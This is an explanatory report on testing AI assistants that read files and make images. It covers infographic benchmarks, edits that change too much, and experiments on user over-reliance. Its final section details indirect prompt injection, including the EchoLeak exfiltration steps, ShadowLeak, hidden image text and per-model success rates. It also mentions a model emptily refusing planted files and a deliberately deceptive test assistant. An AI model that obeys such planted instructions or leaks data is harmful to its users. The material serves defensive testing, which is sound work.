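Image models have improved since IGenBench came out in January 2026, but many of their pictures still have at least one fault. *InfoSceneBench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations in November on 281 prompts for posters, receipts, technical diagrams and similar images. It scored each picture out of 100 on its text, its layout, whether colours and other attributes were on the right items, and whether labels and values kept their intended relationships.

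GPT Image 2, OpenAI's model from April, came first with an average of 93.6, but only 56 percent of its pictures scored at least 90 on all four measures. Of its 197 pictures that reached 90 for text, 40 scored below 90 on another measure. Checking only the text would have passed all 40. The newer GPT Image 2.5 Flare averaged 83.1, so testers can't assume that a higher version number means a more accurate model.

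The best models now handle crowded designs well. GPT Image 2 scored 94.6 on the easiest prompts and 92.4 on the hardest, while Google's older Imagen 4 Ultra dropped from 79.7 to 46.1. But the 56 percent doesn't show an improvement on the 49 percent from IGenBench, because a picture with small errors can still score 90. The text-matching program also didn't deduct points for extra text, so an invented figure would not have lowered the score.

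In ChartGalaxy++, Li and colleagues gave image models a detailed plan of each infographic, listing its elements, their positions and how they were grouped. They then extracted the same information from the finished picture and compared the two. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst had the best overall results, scoring 86 out of 100 for matching the wording, 75 for keeping elements in the right groups and 64 for keeping their spatial relationships. The charity's graphic would still be accurate if a bar moved slightly to the left, but not if a number moved from Hull's group to Leeds's. The extraction relied partly on another model, so some apparent errors may come from the measurement.

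### Drawing the chart or writing code for it

An assistant can make a chart by having an image model generate the pixels or by writing code that plots the data. The image model has to get the height of each bar right as part of the picture, while plotting software calculates it from the number.

In one example from *BizGenEval* (2026), a benchmark of business graphics, the prompt asked for a chart with markers at 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12. Nano Banana Pro put each marker in the right place, but GPT-Image-1.5 drew them all alike.

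*PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical plots made with code written by Gemini 3 Pro to plots generated as images by Nano Banana Pro. The generated images were more attractive and easier to read, but less faithful to the data. Nano Banana Pro drew simple plots accurately, but in crowded ones it invented numbers or repeated elements. The researchers suggest using image generation for simple plots and code for crowded ones.

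If the assistant misreads 41,000 in a report as 14,000, the code it writes to draw the chart will plot 14,000. But the number appears in the code as text, so a program can compare every plotted value with the file, and a grader doesn't have to judge the heights of bars.

*InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods and adds a way to trace and repair each fact. It divides the source material into short passages, then plans the picture as a list of elements. It links each factual element to a passage that supports it and leaves out any element without one. An image model draws the background and illustrations, and code draws the exact text, numbers and charts, along with the arrows and labels that connect them.

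InfoAgent then checks each element and marks it as passed, failed or unknown. If Hull's label is on the wrong bar, the plan shows which passage supports the figure, which bar the label belongs to, and which other elements a correction could affect. InfoAgent repairs as small an area as it can and repeats the relevant checks. It rejects any repair that breaks an essential element that had passed or anything outside the affected part of the plan. It makes up to three rounds of repairs.

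The researchers tested InfoAgent and several alternatives on IGenBench, with these results:

| Method | Questions right | Pictures wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| Image model alone (Qwen-Image) | 43% | 2% |
| The same image model, given InfoAgent's plan as a prompt | 50% | 5% |
| Code for the whole infographic | 82% | 32% |
| InfoAgent without repairs | 88% | 45% |
| InfoAgent with repairs | 93% | 59% |

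Repairs raised the share of wholly correct pictures by 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 18. The plan alone improved the image model's results only slightly, so most of the earlier gain came from drawing the text and charts with code. InfoAgent's lead over Nano Banana Pro's 49 percent is less certain, because that figure comes from the original IGenBench tests. Qwen-Image scored 36 percent by question in those tests and 43 percent in the new ones, so the conditions may have differed. Nano Banana Pro's score shows that a strong image model alone can beat code written for a whole infographic.

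In another test, closer to the case of an uploaded file, Li and colleagues gave InfoAgent 200 requests, each with a fixed set of source material. The share of its pictures that passed the whole checklist was 28.5 percent with repairs and 23.5 percent without. But Qwen-Image passed 17.5 percent of the time without receiving any of the source material, so much of what the checklist required could evidently come from the request or the model's general knowledge. Changing some figures in the source material, as in the file-reading tests, would show whether a picture draws on that material.

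The automatic checks also missed errors. In 120 pictures that people had audited, the checks found 90.6 percent of the critical errors, and the repairs fixed 85.9 percent of those, so InfoAgent found and fixed about 78 percent overall. InfoAgent marked 115 of the 200 pictures as free of critical errors, but the separate evaluation found such errors in nine of them. When sources conflicted, the pass rate on a set of 80 requests fell from 30 to 20 percent. An average request cost 17 cents and took 72 seconds, compared with 4 cents and 18 seconds for Qwen-Image alone.

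### Edits that change too much

Suppose the charity uploads last year's graphic and asks the assistant only to make the headline blue. The assistant may also change the chart below it, and the user has little reason to check the chart again.

Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, measured how far edits spread. They used computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes and gave instructions with only one right result, such as recolouring one triangle to an exact shade. A program could then compare every pixel with the right answer. The score for an edit is

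correctly edited pixels ÷ (all pixels that should change + pixels wrongly changed elsewhere).

If a headline covers 10,000 pixels and the assistant edits 9,000 of them correctly but also changes 5,000 elsewhere, the score is 9,000 ÷ 15,000, or 60 percent. The researchers averaged each score over a range of colour tolerances, from an exact match to a difference people can see at a glance.

Google's Nano Banana 2 scored highest of 11 models on a set of 1,920 problems, with 17.1 percent, and GPT-Image-2 scored 16.3 percent. On a companion set of 600 chart edits, they scored 15.9 and 15.6 percent respectively. Nano Banana 2 scored 64 percent for sorting bars, 29 percent for recolouring a single bar, and less than 1 percent for removing an outlying point from a scatter plot. The scoring is stricter than many users would be, because a model that draws a thin line a few pixels from the right place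 can score close to zero even if the chart looks fine.

The models changed far more of the picture than the instructions called for, especially when the edit was small. When the edit should have covered at least 6 percent of the picture, the typical changed area was one to eight times too large, depending on the model. When it should have covered less than 0.1 percent, the changed area was 50 to 1,400 times too large. At that size, a thousandfold excess means nearly the whole picture changed. These figures include only colour changes that people can usually notice.

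A changed pixel is not necessarily a changed fact, and the shapes in PaintBench carried no facts. A tester who wants to know whether an edit has damaged the charity's graphic therefore needs to compare both the pixels and the facts:

1. Ask the assistant to return the graphic unchanged, and measure the differences. Compression or resizing may alter some pixels even when there is no edit.
2. Mark the area that the edit may change, ask for the edit, and measure the differences outside that area.
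3. Repeat all the fact questions for the edited picture, including those about parts that should have stayed the same.
4. Make several edits in a row, and repeat the comparison with the original after each one.

The test pictures should include patterned backgrounds. In PaintBench, stripes lowered Nano Banana 2's score by 11 percentage points, to about half its score on plain backgrounds.

Limiting the area of an edit can prevent some new errors. When Li and colleagues compared ways to repair 120 infographics, InfoAgent's local repairs changed 12 percent of the picture on average and introduced new errors in four pictures. Regenerating the whole picture changed 67 percent on average and introduced new errors in twelve. For an uploaded image, software can also copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the area the user marked. This may leave a visible seam, but it keeps every figure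 outside that area unchanged.

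## Measuring whether users trust the right answers

A wrong number in a graphic does damage when someone believes it and acts on it. Tests of an assistant's ability to read files and generate images measure how often it makes such mistakes, but not how often users catch them or reject correct answers. To measure both, a tester has to show users both right and wrong outputs.

### Why a questionnaire is not enough

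Suppose a tester wants to know whether the housing charity's staff should get text answers about a report or illustrated ones. One group of 100 people tries the text version, and another group of 100 tries the illustrated version. Each person uses ten of the assistant's answers to make ten decisions, then rates their trust in the assistant from 1 to 7. Seven of the answers are right and three are wrong. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The figures are invented.

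| | Text only | Illustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated trust | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Right answers accepted | 630 of 700 (90%) | 665 of 700 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 300 (40%) | 195 of 300 (65%) |
| Good decisions | 810 of 1,000 (81%) | 770 of 1,000 (77%) |

With the illustrations, users reported more trust on the questionnaire but made worse decisions. Under-reliance (rejecting correct answers) fell from 10 to 5 percent, but over-reliance (accepting wrong ones) rose from 40 to 65 percent. The questionnaire didn't measure which answers people accepted.

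Whether the illustrations do more harm than good also depends on how often the assistant is right. They lead to 5 more good decisions for every 100 right answers and 25 fewer for every 100 wrong ones, so they help overall only if the assistant is right more than five times in six. If the assistant were right 90 percent of the time, the same users would make 89 percent good decisions with illustrations and 87 percent without. Testers should therefore report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, so that readers can recalculate the result for a more accurate assistant. They may also want to weight the errors differently, since a wrong figure in a grant application usually does more harm than a minute spent rechecking a right one.

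Stated trust can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed people an AI model's reasoning about moral scenarios, each consisting of an image and a text. The researchers planted errors in some of the reasoning and varied its tone. When the model's verdict was wrong, people reported errors in 62 percent of cases with a neutral tone and 52 percent with a confident one, but their trust ratings barely changed, from 1.78 to 1.76 out of 7. When the verdict was right, error reports fell from 38 to 31 percent, again with almost no change in trust. A tester who asked only about trust would have concluded that tone made no difference. The study counted a verdict as right if it matched the one most people had given, so these cases are less clear-cut than a misread number.

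Besides over-reliance and under-reliance, a tester should record how often people check an answer against its source and how confident they are in each decision. Confidence is useful if it is higher for good decisions than for bad ones. The test also needs a group with no assistant, because a wrong decision isn't over-reliance if the person would have made it without help.

### What makes people trust an answer about a document

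Citations raise trust even though few people look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The researchers gave some people citations picked at random from other participants' questions. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13.

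People checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 percent. This figure overstates how much they checked, because moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as checking. People gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them. When they had checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations.

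The differences are less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten of them. The researchers also didn't vary whether the answers were correct, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) varied the quality of answers to 30 questions and had crowd workers compare them in pairs. The better answer drew on relevant passages that covered the subject well, while the worse one covered a single aspect or came from the model's memory. The workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. Many preferred an answer that was clearer or gave more practical advice. When they saw the same pairs with explanations of the answers' sources or omissions, they chose the better one in 165 of 300.

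These explanations nearly revealed which answer was better. Some of the worse answers carried a notice that they had "no traceable origin", a warning that an ordinary assistant can't reliably attach to the answers that deserve it. The study also had only 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

*Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2025) tests MuDoC, an assistant that answers questions about a textbook with text and figures from the book. Users can click on a figure or paragraph to open the book at its source. Thirty graduate students solved one problem with TexDoC, a text-only version that left the book in a separate browser tab, and then another with MuDoC. Twenty found MuDoC more trustworthy and three preferred TexDoC.

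The students scored 0.35 points lower with MuDoC on a 12-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 1.4 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so MuDoC may have raised scores slightly or lowered them by somewhat more. It's also unclear whether the pictures caused the extra trust, because MuDoC added pictures and links to the source at the same time, and the students gave the links as their main reason for trusting it. The researchers planted no wrong answers, so they couldn't measure over-reliance.

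### Whether people notice wrong answers

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about videos on the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One group had only the videos. The others could also ask an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. For some of them, the assistant worked normally for two rounds, and then the researchers made it give plausible false answers more than 90 percent of the time in the third.

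When people had not watched the part of the video with the answer, the helpful assistant raised their accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points. But when the assistant turned deceptive, accuracy in such cases fell to about 20 percent, 29 points lower than without an assistant for short videos and 32 points lower for long ones. When people had watched the relevant part, the deceptive assistant lowered their accuracy by only 5 to 9 points.

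The researchers assigned the assistants at random, but people chose whether to watch the video. People without an assistant who skipped the video may have done so because they already knew the answer, so comparing only those who skipped would exaggerate the harm. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, and the harm is still large. For long videos, the published figures imply that people with the deceptive assistant got roughly 43 percent of all questions right, while people with no assistant got more than 70 percent.

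People's average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 whether they had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none at all. But some people did become suspicious. With short videos, people checked 16 percent of answers by watching the relevant part after asking the deceptive assistant, compared with 8 percent for the helpful one. With long videos, they checked 14 percent and 10 percent.

In the third round, the assistant got nearly everything wrong just after earning people's trust. In ordinary use, errors are usually scattered among correct answers, which may make them harder to notice. The experiment shows that people can rely heavily on a wrong assistant without losing confidence, but it doesn't measure how often people over-rely on everyday products.

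Some people don't check a chatbot's answers even when they can easily search the web. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that suggested a wrong answer to half of them and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Whether people checked depended mostly on the person rather than the question: 82 people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere.

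Trusting the chatbot helped people choose the correct answer when it was right and made them less likely to do so when it was wrong. Each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 in the first case and about 0.7 in the second. In an analysis of all the answers together, the two effects cancelled out and trust appeared to make no difference. A test that reports only overall accuracy can therefore hide a strong effect of trust. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

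People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions for their conflicting or misleading search results, so searching may help more with easier questions. People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to check a chatbot. Their results support the advice only weakly, because a person who used other AI tools more than usual on one question was no more likely to get that question right. People who use several AI tools may be better at such tasks to begin with.

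A warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and emotional language, roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The researchers emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may make people more willing to agree with anything the chatbot suggests.

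### What pictures do to belief and memory

A picture can make a claim seem truer without providing any evidence for it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the celebrity at work. One group quickly judged whether each celebrity was alive, and another judged whether each was dead. A photograph of an actor on stage doesn't show whether the actor is still alive. In a similar test, people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw a photograph of a bowl of macadamia nuts beside the claim. The researchers called this feeling of truth "truthiness", a word they borrowed from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

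According to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), the best-supported explanation is that a related photograph makes the claim easier to process. Short verbal descriptions had a similar effect in the 2012 experiments, according to a summary in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. The effect of photographs lasted up to two days in a later experiment, according to The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013).

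Photographs don't always have this effect, though. Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, misled people with false information, but adding photographs did not make them answer "true" more often. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, replicated the original effect several times but found that it depends on the setting in which people judge the claims. Most of this research concerns quick judgments about trivia. It gives a reason to test whether a decorative picture makes people believe a wrong summary of a report, but it can't predict how large the effect would be.

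Many of the images an assistant makes also look like evidence. A chart of evictions, for example, seems to support a claim about evictions more than a photograph of a house does. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) examined this with 212 people and 40 headlines. Half the headlines were true and came with real photographs, and half were false and came with AI-generated images. People rated how realistic each image was and how much evidence it gave for the headline, then rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. For false headlines, each extra point in the realism rating went with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point in the evidence rating with 0.29 points more.

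This doesn't prove that realistic images caused the belief, because someone who already found a headline plausible may have rated its image as more convincing. Every headline had a picture when people first judged it, so the experiment also can't show how much they would have believed the text alone. A separate group that judged the headlines without first rating the images believed the false ones slightly more (4.41 versus 4.14), which suggests that looking closely at a picture may slightly reduce belief in false headlines. Corrections had a much larger effect. After the researchers told people which headlines were false, average belief in them fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the realism of the images made no detectable difference.

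Pictures can also change what people remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked at 24 images for two minutes and played Pac-Man for another two. Depending on their group, they then saw the same images, AI-edited versions, or short AI-generated videos made from either. The edits affected 12 of the 24 images and included adding a military vehicle and changing a woman's expression. The researchers then asked about details of the original images and counted each wrong answer as a false memory. People could also answer that they were unsure.

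| Second set of visuals | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The same images | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the same images | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited images | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Videos made from AI-edited images | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Compared with the control group, the edited images added about 1.5 false memories and the videos of edited images about 2.4. Confidence was significantly higher than in the control group only for the videos of edited images. The visuals carried a notice that they were AI-enhanced, but the experiment had no unlabelled group, so it can't show whether the notice reduced the effect.

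The control group's 2.3 false memories show how many mistakes people make without any edits. Some of the additional false memories may have come from people confusing two versions they had seen minutes apart, rather than from lasting changes to memory. The participants also had no personal connection to the images. Someone who asks an assistant for a bluer sky in a holiday photograph knows about that change, but may not notice others that the assistant made. Testing whether such changes end up in the person's memory of the holiday would require an experiment with people's own photographs and a delay of weeks.

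### Could trust in document pictures carry over to generated ones?

One student who used MuDoC pointed out that its pictures could not be hallucinated, because the system had cut them from the textbook. Taneja and colleagues give the same reason for the students' trust. The pictures were genuine, but MuDoC could still pick one that didn't fit the question, and an AI model wrote the captions, which could mislead students if they were wrong.

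A combined assistant can show a chart copied from a report in one answer and a chart it has generated in the next. Users who have learned to trust the copied charts might also trust the generated ones. MuDoC didn't generate pictures, and none of the other experiments described here tested this hypothesis.

Users who have come to trust an assistant's answers about files may also trust the charts it generates. Møller and colleagues' participants mostly went on believing an assistant that had been reliable for two rounds, even after it began to give false answers. Generated charts can also look much like real ones. But a generated chart has no original in the file, and users who are used to clicking through to the source might become more careful when they can't.

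A fairly simple experiment could test the hypothesis. One group gets five correct answers illustrated with figures from the file, and another gets the same answers as text. Both groups then see the same generated graphic with one wrong number. If the first group accepts the number more often than the second, the earlier figures have increased over-reliance on the generated graphic. A third group should see five correct generated pictures before the same flawed graphic. If it accepts the wrong number as often as the first group, any run of correct pictures has this effect, whether they come from the file or are generated.

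### An experiment with people's own files

The experiments above leave open whether illustrated answers lead people to accept more mistakes about files they use themselves, and whether a link to the source prevents this. An experiment could answer both by independently varying the format of the answers, their correctness and access to the source passage.

Participants bring a report that they use at work and are free to share. The researchers write 12 questions about each report, prepare the answers in advance and check them against the file. They then change one fact in each of three answers, chosen at random for each person, for example by giving Leeds's figure as Hull's. Planting the errors ensures that every group sees the same number, which wouldn't happen if the researchers relied on the assistant's own mistakes.

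Each person joins one of four groups at random:

| | No link to the source | Link to the source passage |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Text answer with a generated chart | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Both formats use the same text, and one adds a chart. The chart shows the same fact as the text, including any error, so any difference between the formats must come from the chart. Separate groups are better than having everyone try every version, because using one version can change how people use the next. In a pilot by Taneja and colleagues, people who used MuDoC first tried to recreate its features in the text-only system.

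Each participant writes a short briefing for a colleague. They decide whether to use, correct or leave out each answer, and earn a small payment for each good decision. Sessions must be supervised so that people in the groups without a link to the report can't open it themselves. Otherwise, the experiment would only measure the convenience of a link.

Using people's own files makes the task more realistic, but familiarity won't necessarily help them spot errors. Someone who wrote a report may notice a wrong figure at once, but in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. Researchers should record who wrote each report and when the participant last read it.

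| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong answers that people use unchanged |
| Under-reliance | Share of right answers that people leave out or change |
| Checking | Share of answers for which people open the source passage, counted separately for right and wrong answers |
| Confidence | Average confidence in good decisions minus average confidence in bad ones |
| Stated trust | A questionnaire at the end |
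| Memory | Share of the planted errors that people later recall as facts from the report |

The main outcome should be over-reliance. Suppose that people use 50 percent of the wrong text answers, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60 percent with illustrations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of wrong answers needed in each format is

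n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.6. This gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 385 after rounding up.

If each participant saw only one wrong answer, the experiment would need 385 people per format. Showing each person three wrong answers would reduce the number of people needed but increase the number of answers, because some people accept almost everything and others almost nothing. Yazan and colleagues' results imply a correlation of about 0.4 between one person's decisions on different wrong answers, so the number of answers has to grow by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.4, or 1.8, to 693. That is 231 people per format and 462 in total. Yazan and colleagues excluded 14 percent of their participants and Møller and colleagues excluded 11 percent, so it would be sensible to allow for a 15 percent loss and recruit 544 people, or 136 per group.

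Each person also sees nine right answers. With the same correlation, these are enough to detect a fall in under-reliance from 10 to 5 percent.

Testing whether the link reduces the effect of illustrations means comparing that effect with and without the link. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects would take about four times as many participants, or roughly 1,850 before allowing for losses. A smaller experiment can still provide an estimate, but a nonsignificant result shouldn't be taken as evidence that the link makes no difference.

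People may also rarely open the link. If they open it for only 10 percent of the wrong answers, it can help them catch at most 10 percent of the errors, however clear the source passage is. A pilot with a few dozen people would show whether this is likely. If it is, the researchers could display the passage beside the answer instead of behind a link.

Because the errors concern documents that people use at work, the researchers must correct them before each participant leaves. They should therefore ask the memory questions first, after a short unrelated task, and then go through the three planted errors with the page open. A message a week later could ask about the same facts, to check that people remember the corrections and not the wrong figures.

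## Testing for hidden instructions in uploaded files

People who rely on an assistant's answers about a file also rely on the file's writer not to have hidden instructions in it. Suppose a consultant sends the housing charity a report containing an instruction, in tiny grey type, for AI assistants to describe the charity's work as a failure. A member of staff uploads the report and asks for a summary. If the assistant obeys the instruction, the summary will be hostile, and the member of staff won't know why.

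Hidden instructions in uploaded files are a form of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that the assistant reads for its user. The user is the attacker in direct prompt injection but the victim in the indirect kind, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. One planted document can affect everyone whose assistant reads it.

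The attack works because the file shares the context window with the user's request, so the model has to work out which instructions to obey. Developers can label the file as untrusted, but the model still has to interpret the label correctly. The instructions can also be in an image. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in photographs by matching the text to the background, and GPT-4-turbo, an older model, obeyed them up to 64 percent of the time.

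### What a planted instruction can do

If an assistant can only write answers, an instruction hidden in a file can only change those answers. If the assistant can also generate images, the instruction could make it put a false figure or a stranger's web address into a charity's graphic, which reaches people who never saw the file. If the assistant copies the instruction itself into the graphic, another person's assistant might read and obey it. An assistant with access to email or the web could also send private data to the attacker.

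Researchers at Aim Security found a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. They called it EchoLeak. It worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sent the victim an email containing planted instructions.
2. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with private material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put some of the private material into the web address of an image in its answer.
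4. The victim's app requested that address to display the image, and the request carried the data to the attacker.

*EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of an attack that didn't require the victim to click on anything. It describes three defences that failed. A classifier missed the planted instructions, and the software that removed outside links missed links written in an alternative format. The app loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would itself fetch the attacker's address.

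Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that nobody had exploited it. The instructions came in an email, not an uploaded file, but a file's text enters the context window in the same way.

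*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the tool find private data and visit a web address that contained the data. The researchers who found the flaw reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests. Because the request came from the service's own servers, it might leave no trace on the user's computer. A tester looking for leaks therefore has to check the server that would receive the data.

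In a text-only assistant, an image in an answer might look suspicious, and the developer could block all images. An assistant that reads files and generates images has to display the images it generates, so its app must distinguish them from images at addresses that came from a file.

### Building the test

The planted instruction should have a harmless goal that is easy to recognise and that no ordinary answer would meet by chance.

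| Planted goal | Harmless marker | Real attack it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the answer | An invented word on the last line | An advertisement or a false claim |
| Replace the answer | A fixed, harmless phrase | A false summary |
| Change the picture | A small green triangle in one corner | A false figure or another organisation's logo |
| Send data out | An invented code sent to the tester's own server | A leaked password or private email |

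Each test file needs three matched versions: a clean one, one containing the planted instruction, and one that mentions the marker in an ordinary sentence with no instruction. The third version shows whether the marker appears in the output merely because it is in the file. For example, an assistant might quote an odd word in a graphic without following any instruction.

The tester should also prepare each version as a Word document, a scan without a text layer, and an ordinary PDF. OpenAI's API sends the model only text from the Word document, only page images from the scan, and both from the PDF. The format can therefore affect whether a hidden instruction reaches the model. For example, software that extracts text will pick up white text on a white page, but a page image won't show it.

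As in the missing-file tests, testers make the same two requests for each version, one for a written summary and one for a graphic, each in a new conversation. If the marker appears more often in the graphics than in the summaries, the image tool may be adding to the risk. If the green triangle is in the rewritten prompt, the main model followed the instruction. If it is only in the picture, the image tool probably got it from a page image.

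Some test conversations should run for several turns. Brodt and colleagues describe planted instructions that take effect only after a later event, such as the user thanking the assistant. An assistant could therefore give a clean summary of the charity's report and still add the triangle when the user asks for a graphic ten minutes later.

Each run needs separate scores for whether the attack succeeded, whether the answer was useful, and whether the assistant warned the user, because an attack can succeed even when the answer is correct. In one test in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model gave an author's correct year of birth and then added the attacker's marker below it. The tester should also measure usefulness on the clean files, to catch an assistant that resists attacks by refusing everything.

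Suppose that 200 planted files give these invented results:

| | User warned | User not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Marker appeared | 6 | 18 |
| Marker did not appear | 90 | 86 |

The attack success rate is 24 in 200, or 12 percent. The 18 cases in which the assistant obeyed without a warning are the most serious. In another 86 cases, the assistant ignored the instruction but didn't mention it, so the user might pass the file to a colleague whose assistant is more likely to obey it.

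Warnings are useful only if false ones are rare. In this example, the assistant warned about 48 percent of the planted files. If it also warned about 2 percent of clean files, and one uploaded file in 1,000 were planted, only about one warning in 43 would be real, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

Models with similar safety scores can differ in how often they warn users about planted instructions. In tests by the security company Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 found a planted instruction, it typically told the user and explained the problem. A user who got an empty response would probably assume a technical fault and upload the same file again.

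### Seven upload services in 2025

In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven commercial services would obey instructions in uploaded files. They put one of four plainly worded instructions in the middle of a Word document, uploaded the document through each service's ordinary website and made a general request, such as for a summary. The instructions were to claim that the document couldn't be processed, to reply with an unrelated sentence, to send the user to a website, or to describe the document as outdated and mostly useless.

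| Service | False error | Unrelated sentence | Website | Hostile description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ignored | Ignored | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Perplexity | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Obeyed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

The hostile description worked on five of the seven services, more than any other attack. It is also the hardest for a user to notice. A user would easily spot an irrelevant reply about the weather, but could take a summary that calls a report outdated as an honest opinion. A test that uses only instructions with obvious effects may miss the attacks that matter most. To test for this attack safely, a tester can plant an instruction to call an invented report "brief" and compare how often that word appears in summaries of the report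 with and without the instruction.

In another test, Lian and colleagues planted an instruction to collect any secrets from the conversation and put them in a link. Grok 3 took a password the user had typed earlier and added it to the web address it recommended. Unlike in EchoLeak, the user would still have had to click the link for the password to leak.

The results show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. The table gives one verdict for each service and attack, but Kimi's responses varied between identical tests. One failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works half the time could easily fail in a single test. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3 percent. The services have also changed since 2025. The tests covered only written answers, so they don't show whether the same instructions would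 have altered a generated picture.

### Text compared with page images

Some researchers have proposed converting untrusted documents into page images as a defence, because models seem less likely to obey commands in images. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this with 191 question-answering sources, including research papers and encyclopedia-style passages. They gave six models the same questions, documents and planted commands, once as text and once as page images. In the system prompt, they told the models to treat the documents as untrusted.

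The commands were to add a marker after the answer, put the marker and the answer on one line, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first for text and then for page images.

| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74 → 5 | 72 → 11 | 99 → 78 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78 → 0 | 72 → 0 | 30 → 1 |
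| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 → 47 | 98 → 60 | 31 → 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65 → 4 | 62 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65 → 1 | 89 → 7 | 4 → 0 |

Averaged over the six models, page images cut the success rate of hidden commands from 63 to 10 percent for adding a marker, from 66 to 13 percent for changing the format, and from 27 to 13 percent for replacing the answer. Nearly all of the remaining successes at replacing the answer came from Qwen, which obeyed that command in 78 percent of cases with page images. A tester who tried only the marker command on Qwen with page images would have found it almost safe.

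The way the command was presented also affected how often Qwen followed it. When Liu and colleagues put the command on its own page and worded it to refer to the user's question, Qwen added the marker in 51 to 59 percent of page-image tests, depending on the kind of marker. Larger type and sharper images each raised the success rate of one replacement command by more than 25 percentage points. Blurring the pages would lower the success rate, but the coarsest images in these tests also made Qwen's answers to ordinary questions worse.

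The images had little effect on usefulness when the models answered the original questions, with scores between 93 and 102 percent of those with text. But when a question required two separate passages, Qwen's score fell to 62 percent of its text score. A user who asks how the charity's spending on page 3 compares with its results on page 12 might get worse answers in exchange for the added security.

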